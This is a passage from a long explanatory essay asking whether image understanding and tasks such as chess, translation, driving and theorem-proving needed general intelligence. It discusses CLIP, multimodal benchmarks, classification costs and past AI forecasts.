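Karpathy mistook the locker room for a hallway, which would have lost him a point on a test of scene labels, but he still understood the joke.

He doubted the argument that more data and a few training tricks would be enough. He thought finding the right training data would be as hard as designing the right algorithm, and that a computer might need a body and years of experience of the world.

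### Questions that require looking

Understanding a joke is hard to grade. In 2015 Donald Geman and three colleagues proposed a more formal exam, the Visual Turing Test, in which a program answers a series of yes-or-no questions about a photograph of a city street. Software generates the questions, and a human operator supplies the right answers and throws out any ambiguous ones. For the street photograph described at the start, the program might have to say whether there is a person in the left half, whether there is only one, whether she is carrying something, and whether she is closer to the camera than the car.

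Most street photographs contain a person, so a program could answer "yes" to "Is there a person?" without looking and usually be right. The software therefore asks only questions whose answers it can't predict. To choose them, it searches a collection of labelled photographs for those that fit all the answers so far, and asks a question only if the answer would be "yes" for about half of them. A program that guesses will get 20 such questions right about once in a million attempts.

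This uses up photographs quickly, because each answer rules out about half of those remaining. A collection of 10,000 would shrink to about 78 after seven questions, and the designers required at least 80 for an estimate. They avoided the problem by ignoring earlier questions about other parts of the picture.

The test covers only people and vehicles, their attributes and their relationships. It has no questions about the dog or why the woman is running, so a program could pass it without understanding anything about the joke on the scale. Researchers now mostly test general-purpose models on collections of open questions, like the VQA collection of 2015. These questions can be about anything, but a model may be able to answer some of them without using the image. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* that some of these collections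 mainly measure skill with language.

### How CLIP learned from captions

CLIP, the OpenAI model that clearly beat an older network on ObjectNet, has no fixed list of labels. Its developers trained it on pictures collected from the internet with their accompanying text, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People had already written that text for their own reasons, so CLIP didn't need workers to check labels as ImageNet did.

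CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP calculates how similar the two lists are, on a scale from −1 to 1. In training, it takes a batch of captioned pictures and compares every picture with every caption. Here is an invented batch of three captioned pictures.

| | "My dog at the beach" | "Red car for sale" | "Bicycle by a wall" |
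|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the car | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The program turns a row into probabilities by multiplying each score by a constant, raising *e* to the result and dividing by the sum of these values across the row. With a constant of 10, the first row gives *e*³, *e*² and *e*¹, or 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. The dog photograph is therefore matched to the dog caption with a probability of 67%, the car caption with 24% and the bicycle caption with 9%. The program does the same down each column to calculate how likely each picture is to belong to a given caption. It then adjusts both networks so that the right pairs score higher and the wrong pairs lower.

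Picking the right caption out of three is easy. But *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) gives typical batch sizes of 16,000 or 32,000 image-caption pairs, and a batch that large will include many dogs. To pick the right caption, the networks have to learn what distinguishes a whippet from a greyhound, or a beach from a garden.

To use CLIP as a classifier, you write a sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the program picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. *CMA-CLIP* (2021) describes this procedure. Adding a category takes one more sentence and no training photographs. The developers tested CLIP on more than 30 existing collections and found that it could compete with earlier classifiers trained specifically for the task.

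But CLIP can only rate how well a sentence fits a picture, and can't write the sentence itself. It might give a high score to "a man who doesn't know that someone's foot is on his scale" because the picture contains a man, a foot and a scale.

### How a picture gets into a language model

A multimodal model can write about a picture because it joins an image encoder to a language model. In the LLaVA models, which academic researchers often study, software first scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide. CLIP's image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects its surroundings. A small network then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words it works with. The language model receives the 576 image tokens along with the user's question and produces an answer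 one token at a time.

Karpathy had wondered how anyone could gather data to teach a computer how a scale works. People had already written about how scales work, how presidents behave and how we feel about our weight. The language model had learned from that text before anyone connected the model to an image encoder.

### Worse at naming than their own encoders

In 2024 Zhang, Unell and colleagues at Stanford found that vision-language models were surprisingly bad at plain image classification (*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*). They gave GPT-4 ImageNet photographs with the list of 1,000 labels, and it named 60.6% correctly, while two CLIP-style encoders scored 74.8% and 79.2%. The public models they tried could not process such a long list, and without it the best one scored 32.3%. The LLaVA models contain the encoder that scored 74.8% on its own,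 plus a language model that makes them at least 20 times larger.

The team tested several explanations on the public models. Rewording the question changed one LLaVA model's ImageNet score by about three points at most. Shortening the list of labels helped, but the model was still six points behind its encoder with only two labels to choose from. Having it score every label instead of writing an answer freely raised its accuracy to 47.6% at best.

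To check whether the language model was losing information about the picture, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model's last layer. That classifier scored 77.1%, compared with 85.2% for one trained on the encoder's own output, so most of the information was still there, but the model couldn't turn it into the right word. When the researchers trained the connecting network on ImageNet photographs, with the labels as text answers, the model's score rose to 85.7%.

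The researchers concluded that the models had been trained on too few pictures paired with the names of objects. The more often a category appeared in a model's training data, the better the model did on it. A broad model does not automatically have every narrow skill, but this gap came from the training data, and developers could close it by changing that data. A model given extra training on labels also did 11.8% better on harder questions about the same objects, such as where a plant grows or what a tool is for.

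Later tests found smaller gaps.

| Test | General-purpose model | CLIP-style encoder | Classifier trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 60.6% (GPT-4) | 79.2% | not tested |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | 77.2% (GPT-4o) | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Kisel and colleagues, corrected labels, 625 categories | 82.4% (GPT-4o) | 87.1% | 90.0% |

Part of the improvement came from better models and the rest from better tests. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 625 photographs in several test formats. It scored 99.6% when choosing among four labels with the three wrong ones picked at random, 90.7% when the wrong ones were labels that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when choosing among all 1,000 labels. The models also sometimes wrote a label that was not on the list, such as "seagull", which ImageNet doesn't include. One model did so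 for 27% of the photographs, and replacing each of those answers with the closest label on the list raised its score by about ten points. Earlier studies had marked such answers wrong.

On the complete set of corrected labels, GPT-5.4 was still 11 points behind the best CLIP-style encoder, probably in part because that set includes hundreds of animal species that Kisel's team had left out as too hard to annotate. GPT-5.4 did well on images that required reading. Volkov and colleagues picked out 284 photographs in which the object can be identified only from the writing on it. GPT-5.4 scored nine points above its usual level on these, while EfficientNetV2, which was trained only on labelled pictures, scored almost seven points below its own.

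### Back to the locker room

Karpathy was working at OpenAI when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and he reported on Twitter that the model had solved his test. He also worried that its training data might have included his blog post or something based on it. Because the photograph is old and much discussed, a correct explanation no longer shows whether a model worked out the joke or remembered someone else's explanation. It is better to test models on each step in his list separately, using pictures they are less likely to have seen in training.

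Mirrors don't seem to make objects much harder to recognise. Volkov and colleagues found 228 photographs where the object to name was a reflection. GPT-5.4 was right on 75.4% of these, compared with 77.9% of all the photographs with one valid label. However, Karpathy asked for the ability to know that something is a reflection, which is harder than recognising it in a mirror.

Models have had more difficulty working out where things are. The joke depends on Obama's toe being on the scale rather than in front of it. Ramachandran and colleagues marked pairs of patches in pictures of rooms and asked which patch was further away. GPT-4o was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a specialised depth program. Given a blank image with two patches marked on it, GPT-4o matched the right answers 54.2% of the time, mostly by answering that patches near the top right corner were further away.

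The same study tested whether models could locate objects, using a method that resembles the Visual Turing Test. It divided the picture into nine parts, asked the model whether each contained any of the object, discarded the empty parts and repeated the process on the rest. A rectangle counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by roughly half or more. GPT-4o scored 60.6 out of 100, while a specialised detector scored 90.1 even under the same constraints.

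GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current models may well do better. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, did better on depth. On a small set of the rooms that were hardest for GPT-4o, o3 was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

There is less evidence on whether models can tell what people in a picture can see. In *Vision Models at the Frontier*, an early tester describes asking a model whether a character could see someone on the other side of a barrier. The model said no if the barrier was tall and yes if it was low. This is the right kind of question, since the joke in the Obama photo works only because Nicholson can't see Obama's foot, but the tester doesn't report how often the model answered correctly.

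*Humor in Pixels* (2025) compares explanations of online comics written by people and by models. The human explanation was preferred for 48 of the 70 comics, so models did at least as well on nearly a third of them, which is far beyond anything Karpathy had seen in 2012. But comics test something slightly different from the photograph he chose. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers only works meant to convey more than the literal scene, such as memes and cartoons. A cartoonist leaves out what doesn't matter and often adds words. Souza's photograph has no caption, and a viewer has to notice one toe among several people and their reflections.

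Karpathy's guess that computers would need bodies now looks wrong, at least for explaining photographs, because GPT-4 learned from text and pictures without having a body. He was right that training data would be as big a problem as algorithms, and the Stanford team reached the same conclusion when it looked for the cause of the models' poor labelling.

### What it costs to ask a general model

Most people who use image classification need to know whether a photograph shows a cat, not why it is funny, and they may need to know this for millions of photographs. *Star Light, Star Bright* (2026), a test of models on pictures of the night sky, puts the price of one question about one picture in October 2026 at about $0.0007 with a Gemini model and $0.0025 with a Claude model.

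A graphics processor running a small network such as ResNet-50 can comfortably label 1,000 photographs a second, or 3.6 million an hour. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, labeling those 3.6 million photographs costs $1, compared with $2,520 using the Gemini model and $9,000 using the Claude model.

If collecting and labelling examples and training the small classifier costs $10,000, the Gemini model is cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 14 million photographs. An animal shelter with 50,000 would pay $35, and it could change the categories by rewriting the question. General models have made image classification available to people for whom it was never worth building a system. An encoder such as CLIP is a useful compromise, since it also accepts new labels without training and doesn't run a language model for every picture.

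Energy use follows the same pattern. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a comparison of 88 models on ten tasks in which models trained for one task used much less energy than general-purpose ones. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token on inputs that combined text and images as on text alone.

Dedicated classifiers therefore still make sense for work that is repetitive, urgent or done on battery power. A camera that looks for faces 30 times a second checks 108,000 pictures an hour, which would cost about $76 an hour at the Gemini price. Small battery-powered devices may not be able to supply the several watts that a multimodal model needs, according to *Seeing at the Edge* (2026). Dedicated programs are still more accurate on many tasks.

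### Did understanding scenes need general intelligence?

People who called vision AI-complete can point out that no narrow system ever explained a photograph like Souza's. Reasonably good answers to open questions about pictures came only when engineers connected image encoders to language models that could already translate, write programs and discuss people's feelings. This roughly fits Mueller's definition, since the same machine now handles many of the problems he thought would be solved together. It also fits the limits of the knowledge-based programs of the 1970s, which could not be extended to handle arbitrary scenes without knowledge of nearly everything.

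Part of this argument is true by definition, however, since a system that can answer any question about any picture can't be narrow. The interesting claim is about how much breadth the task requires. A model could know enough about scales, mirrors and presidents to explain the joke and still lack many human abilities.

In the white paper *Visual General Intelligence*, published in August 2026, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues ask whether learning from images and video could lead to general intelligence, and deliberately avoid settling on one definition. Several contributors think today's systems lack important abilities. One of them, Yuki Asano, writes that the strongest visual systems "are not general in the way that matters". Developers train them once on a huge dataset and then leave them essentially fixed, whereas a baby keeps learning from whatever it sees, without labels or goals.

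Another contributor, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about current methods. He defines visual intelligence as the ability to solve any visual task without training for each one, and expects large video-generating models to achieve it. His experiments with mixed-up pictures showed that a classifier can rely on texture, but a model that generates a video of an elephant must also get the shape, light and shadows right. He cites Google's Veo 3, which can outline objects, trace edges and solve simple mazes without training for any of these tasks. If he is right, a system could become very good at seeing while remaining poor at much else, which would be strong evidence against the idea that vision needs general intelligence.

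Arguably, even open-ended vision did not need general intelligence, because the models that do it don't have it. The models' mistakes about depth and position don't support this argument, since they are failures of vision and suggest that full vision has not arrived yet. The argument works only if the models see well and fall short at something other than vision. Asano's objection points to a shortfall of this kind, since a viewer can get Souza's joke in half a second without learning anything lasting from it.

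The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have it at a human level. If so, open-ended vision and general intelligence appeared in the same machines within a few years of each other, as people who called vision AI-complete would have expected. Hendrycks and colleagues use a stricter definition based on ten abilities. Under that definition, a model that understands the photograph but falls well short on several of the ten shows that this kind of understanding does not require general intelligence.

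The Jargon File's claim was about a system that sees as well as a human, which is harder to test. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, still regard human vision as the standard to beat on many tasks, though computers are now better at some. They also note that people rarely use all the information their eyes could give them. A baseball player needs to know where the ball is going and can ignore the rest of the scene. A machine could therefore do most of the visual work that people pay for, and explain most of their photographs, without anyone knowing whether it sees as well as they do.

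## Chess, translation, driving and mathematics compared

Image classifiers that choose from a fixed list never needed general intelligence, but only broad models have answered open questions about pictures well. This difference could be specific to vision. People have also thought that chess, translation, driving and research mathematics required general intelligence, and machines now do at least some version of each.

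### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether any chess program would ever beat every human player. He thought such programs might exist, but that "they will not be exclusively chess players", because playing that well would require general intelligence. A machine that could only play chess eventually refuted this claim, which was bolder than anything he wrote about the letter A three years after the book.

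His argument came from Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and psychologist. Experiments had shown that chess experts recognise a position as a type that calls for a certain strategy, rather than working through long sequences of moves. Hearst concluded that programs without a general ability to recognise patterns would never match the best players. Some founders of AI had started from a similar premise but hoped that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, quotes a history that describes this hope.

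IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, mostly by searching. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means considering 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, positions. At about 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. But a program can skip most of them. If one of Black's replies wins White's queen, White's move is bad, and the program need not look at the other 34 replies. If the program always examined the best move first, it would need to examine only about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, positions, which would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds. No program orders moves that well, but Deep Blue had about three minutes for each move.

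Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong". In a 2017 Q&A with Quartz, he said he had expected machines to approach human ability slowly and level off just below it, but that chess had made him wonder whether they would pass it and keep going. In 2023 he said that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

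Hearst was right about how people play chess but wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play the same way. The search worked because the rules of chess fit on a page, every game ends in a clear result, and nothing outside the board matters.

### Translation and the box in the pen

In 1951 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose estimates for print readers Dreyfus had quoted, became the first person to earn a living from work on machine translation. By 1960 he thought the field's main goal was hopeless. His argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) centred on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy called John who finds the toy box he has been looking for.

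"Pen" can mean something to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. When a story says that a toy box is in a pen, a reader picks the enclosure at once, knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that a thing has to be smaller than its container. Grammar does not help, since both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. The rest of the story helps little because it never says how big anything is.

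Other researchers hoped that a program could choose a word's meaning from the words nearby. Bar-Hillel answered with two sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are present must give "pen" the same meaning in both and will get one wrong. Adding a rule that "in the pen" always refers to an enclosure would handle both sentences but fail on "The ink was in the pen".

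When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since people can infer an unlimited number of facts from a few. Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

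He still saw a use for translation machines. A machine could do part of the work and a human editor could correct it, much as bank clerks read the cheques a machine rejects. He warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that a method that completes 80% of a task needs only a little more effort to finish it.

Engineers took his advice on partial machines, although they did not always use editors. The early systems used rules that people wrote by hand, and later ones learned from large collections of translated text. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the difference with "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system with rules for single sentences may well translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system still uses the method of nearby words, but a machine does the counting. It learns from thousands of texts how translators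 rendered "duck", and it picks the verb if the verb is more common near "football".

Neural networks produced more fluent translations but often got the meaning wrong. In 2017 Hofstadter complained to Quartz that Google Translate had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup". *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation systems on 1,200 ambiguous items, each with a sensible translation and a wrong one. The systems chose correctly 60.1% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Sixty years after Bar-Hillel's article, narrow systems were useful to millions of people but still weak on the problem he had raised.

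General language models then overtook them. In WMT, the main yearly contest for translation systems, organisers also enter human translations, and annotators judge these alongside the machines' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the language pairs for which annotators marked every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. A broader measure is whether the human translation was in the top group, meaning that no system was clearly better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was in that group for only 6 of 15 pairs in 2025, and that the best system was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model.

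*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below general language models on every task. Most teams in the contest entered language models with extra training in translation, so the line between dedicated and general systems is not sharp. These models are specialists, but their knowledge of everyday things such as boxes and pens comes from the broad training they had first.

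The contest compares machines with whichever translators the organisers hired, and Kim and colleagues found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. So the results do not show that machines beat the best translators. Hofstadter had told Quartz that a computer could not match a person at literary translation unless it could think. In 2025 literary texts were the easiest kind for the machines, but the English literary text was an amateur's story from a fan-fiction site. The best systems still struggled with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes one widely used test as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the 2026 contest as much harder.

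*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes asking Claude what "pen" meant in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen." Claude chose a playpen or animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel's article was probably in Claude's training data, as Karpathy's blog post may have been in GPT-4's, so the blogger also tried "what suit was the king". Claude said that it meant a suit of cards, and gave sensible answers about what would change its mind. Farrell objects that the original was never a clean test, because John might live on a farm and have left his box in a sheep pen. A translator would need to know which enclosure it was, but the reader's knowledge of sizes rules out a writing pen either way, which was Bar-Hillel's point.

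Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. He was closer to right in an earlier article, Bar-Hillel (1953), which said that fully automatic, accurate translation would need trillions of bits of storage, programs that learned, or both, as well as a machine much closer to human versatility than any in prospect. A language model with 500 billion eight-bit weights takes up four trillion bits, learns from examples and is far more versatile than a translation engine. He later grew more pessimistic, and Bar-Hillel (1962) held that unaided machines would "never approach" qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

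### Driving

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells driver-assistance software, has said that full self-driving depends on solving AI for the real world. Hofstadter gave Quartz an example of what that might involve. He was on his way to give a talk in Chicago when he got caught in a traffic jam. Some drivers were crossing the grass to the other side of the motorway, and a few had got stuck in the mud. He had to decide whether to risk following them, and then how far over the speed limit to drive, which depended on how much being late mattered. On this account, driving is not a bounded task, because anything in a person's life can affect it.

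Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By its own figures, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. If the average ride is five miles, 400,000 rides a week come to about 100 million miles a year, which is still only one mile for every 30,000 that Americans drive.

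Waymo's service leaves out most of what Hofstadter described. The passenger decides whether the trip is worth making, and the car is not expected to break the speed limit when the passenger is late for a lecture. Waymo chooses the areas, maps them in detail beforehand and can suspend the service in bad weather. The car still has to recognise the people and objects around it, predict where they will go and steer safely between them.

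A driverless car can also send a request to staff at a remote centre when its software is uncertain what to do. This works like the rejection of a doubtful cheque, except that a car at a junction needs an answer in seconds, while a bank can leave the cheque until the morning. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars usually treated a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars sat blocking the streets.

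Most of Waymo's system was built only for driving, so progress so far has come mainly from narrow AI. Waymo has also adapted Google's general-purpose Gemini model to help interpret rare scenes, where Musk and Hofstadter would most expect a narrow system to fall short. Nobody has built a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather and without a support centre. Such a car would be a much better test of their view.

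### Research mathematics

Experts treated mathematics as exceptionally hard for AI, though no single author is famous for saying it needs general intelligence, as Hofstadter is for chess. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, and they put proving new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals last, in 2066.

Narrow programs had already proved a few open conjectures. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. The problem could be stated in a few short equations, which the program combined in an enormous number of ways until it found a proof. As late as 2024, the narrower approach still looked better to some observers. Centrone and colleagues wrote that language models did poorly at genuine reasoning, and contrasted them with AlphaProof, a mathematics program that combined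 symbolic reasoning with learning by trial and error.

In mathematics, general models produced new results in 2026. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a decades-old problem, finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model available to the public.

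A proof is much easier to check than to find, and software can check it if someone writes it in a suitable form. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with such a version. Checkable answers also help in training, because a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the correct attempts. But a chess program can start with all the relevant information, while a proof may use an idea from any branch of mathematics, so a model trained on very wide-ranging text has an advantage in finding that idea.

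These results do not show that mathematics needs general intelligence. The models are broad, but a broad model can be very good at proofs and still be poor at judging which of two objects in a photograph is further away. We also do not know whether a system trained only on mathematics could have done as well given the same effort.

### Which tasks fell to narrow systems

The table splits translation and driving into easier and harder versions because machines did the easier version of each well before the harder one, or without doing the harder one.

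| Task | Who thought it needed more than a narrow system | When and how machines did it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating anyone at chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | 1997, by search | Narrow |
| Naming objects in photographs | Dreyfus, 1965, on one reading | 2012 to 2015, by convolutional networks | Narrow |
| Translating well enough to get the gist | Few people | 2000s and 2010s, by statistics and neural networks | Narrow |
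| Translating as well as a hired translator | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | About 2024, in some languages, by language models | Broad |
| Driving in mapped cities | Musk, 2022, on one reading | From 2020, by dedicated systems | Mostly narrow |
| Driving anywhere | Hofstadter, 2017 | Not yet | Unknown |
| Proving new theorems | Nobody in particular | 2026, by language models | Broad |

Narrow systems succeeded at closed tasks with checkable answers, and broad systems succeeded at several open ones. A task is closed if its designers can list the possible answers and everything that bears on them. Chess is closed by nature. Engineers made image classification nearly closed by fixing the labels, and Waymo made driving closer to closed by choosing which streets its cars would use. Translation is hard to close in this way because the right translation of a sentence may depend on any fact. Broad systems also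 succeeded at mathematics, although its answers are checkable, so checkable answers alone don't determine which kind of system succeeds.

Image classification is therefore fairly typical of these tasks, but it resembles translation more than chess. Deep Blue did exactly what Hofstadter had said a narrow program could not do. In vision and translation, narrow systems did a limited version of the task that was worth paying for, and general models later did the version the sceptics had in mind.

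### The attempts that people forget

Six or seven famous tasks are a poor sample because we remember successes like Deep Blue more readily than the narrow attempts that failed. A list of tasks that machines have mastered also leaves those failures out.

Many AI projects fell short of their goals. Muehlhauser recounts that in 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text, and that the government then cancelled its funding for translation research. Doug Lenat worked for almost forty years on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, without producing anything like Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia. Programs that tried to interpret photographs by using knowledge of the scene also fell short.

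Counting only finished tasks can exaggerate how often experts were wrong to call a task AI-complete. Suppose experts have given 20 tasks that label. Narrow systems have done eight of them, broad systems have done four, and no machine has done the other eight. Narrow systems did two thirds of the finished tasks, which makes the experts look badly mistaken. But they did only 40% of all 20, and the unfinished tasks are probably the ones that narrow methods suit least.

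The dates bias the sample too. No general model was worth using before about 2020, so any task that machines mastered earlier was mastered by a narrow system. Since then the bias has favored general models, because once one can do a job, few people will spend ten years finding out whether a narrow system could have done it as well. A general model's success at a task therefore shows that generality was enough, but not that the task required it.

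The best evidence that a task needs breadth is therefore a long record of serious narrow attempts that fell short. Translation has such a record, as researchers worked on it for about seventy years with rules, statistics and specialised networks, and companies with strong incentives to succeed were still selling dedicated engines when general models outperformed them. Mathematics provides much less of this evidence, because far fewer people worked on automatic provers, and with much less money.

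### How the forecasts did

People also misremember old predictions about AI. Muehlhauser traced many of the well-known forecasts to their sources and found that researchers did overpromise, mostly between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerated the hype. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. His 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years was less extreme than it sounds, because he went on to explain that people would keep many jobs, such as face-to-face services, where machines would have a smaller advantage.

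In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser suspects that many early researchers doubted progress would be fast but had less reason to say so in print. He also warns against drawing conclusions from a collection of 65 published forecasts, because about 70% came from three small groups and the people who collected them moved in some of the same circles.

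Surveys avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask. In 2016, 352 AI scientists answered Grace's survey, and she repeated it with the same questions in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with what had happened by about 2023. The table updates some of his comparisons. Each forecast is the year by which the typical expert thought there was a 50% chance of success.

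| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | By 2024, in major languages |
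| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

When Alexander checked, the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, about as good as such forecasts get. The 2022 group was too late on all nine milestones that machines had reached. It gave future dates for some they had already reached, including the 2019 poker win. It expected five others to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey closed.

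Alexander doubts that the 2016 group knew much more than the 2022 group. Experts in both years seem to have put easy-sounding tasks a few years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty years away. If experts give the same distances whenever they are asked, a group asked at the right time will look accurate by luck. The 2016 answers also varied with how the question was framed, a sign that they didn't rest on much knowledge. The experts predicted that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138. For image classification, they gave 2020 when asked for the year by which success had a 50% chance, but when asked for a probability, they gave 50% for 2026.

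The experts were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander estimates the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In 2016 the experts expected AI to do laundry about 45 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Hinton made the opposite mistake in his advice about radiologists, because he expected AI to take over a whole profession soon after it made progress on one of the profession's tasks.

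Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticizes the habit of assuming that future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, shortly after AlexNet had learned to name objects without such rules. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do and left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

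Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in itself, given the data available and how well evolution has fitted people for it. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, but hardly any to perfect scientific reasoning, so people may be relatively easy to beat at science. He wrote this in March 2025, disagreeing with economists who listed scientific skill among the things that would protect a job. OpenAI's mathematics papers came out 19 months later. The same reasoning would have made recognising objects look very hard, but machines did that in 2015.

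## How to judge a claim that a capability does or does not need general intelligence

Some researchers wrongly thought image classification would require general intelligence, and others wrongly took a machine's success at it as a sign that general intelligence was near. People now make both kinds of claim about newer abilities, and understanding why the earlier claims were wrong can help in judging them.

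### What a fitted function can do

Darwiche thought the success of neural networks revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. Researchers had known for decades that a neural network could represent any function from inputs to outputs. After 2012 they learned that the functions for certain tasks, such as naming objects, were simple enough to fit with the data and computers they had. Users had also accepted a looser standard for success. A phone camera that fails to find a face takes a blurred picture, and an automated phone line that misunderstands a caller passes the call to a person.

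He compared the new abilities with those of animals. Eagles see better than any machine could in 2017, dogs respond to speech and parrots imitate it, but none of them can build a telescope. A machine could likewise see well and still be unable to do most of what people do.

This explains image classifiers well, but it predicted later developments less well. Darwiche doubted that fitted functions would work in new situations, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A list of left and right turns will get a driver to a destination, but if a road is closed, the driver needs a map. No list of reasonable length can include a detour for every possible closure. Darwiche also recalled the expert systems of the 1980s, programs of hand-written rules that reportedly outperformed doctors at some diagnoses but proved useful only for a limited range of tasks.

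Developers also made today's language models by fitting a function to data so that it predicts the next word of a text, and these models have proved new theorems. Darwiche's defenders can reply that a model working on a proof for hours applies its function many thousands of times and uses its earlier output as notes, which is more like consulting a map than following a list of turns. Darwiche made a similar point about the Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search. But if we accept this reply, knowing that a system was made by fitting a function doesn't tell us how narrow it will be.

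A looser standard also matters because a method that can't solve a problem exactly may still be good enough to use. Šekrst (2020) points out in *AI-Completeness* that finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem for computers, yet people often find routes close to the best one.

Šekrst also describes a checkable definition of "AI-complete" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and if we can rewrite any other problem that people can solve as a case of it. Chess doesn't qualify, because a chessboard can hold only a limited amount of information. ImageNet classification doesn't qualify either, because even if we photographed a written question, the correct label would be the name of an object, not the answer to the question. Open-ended conversation qualifies, since we can ask about anything in it.

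### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

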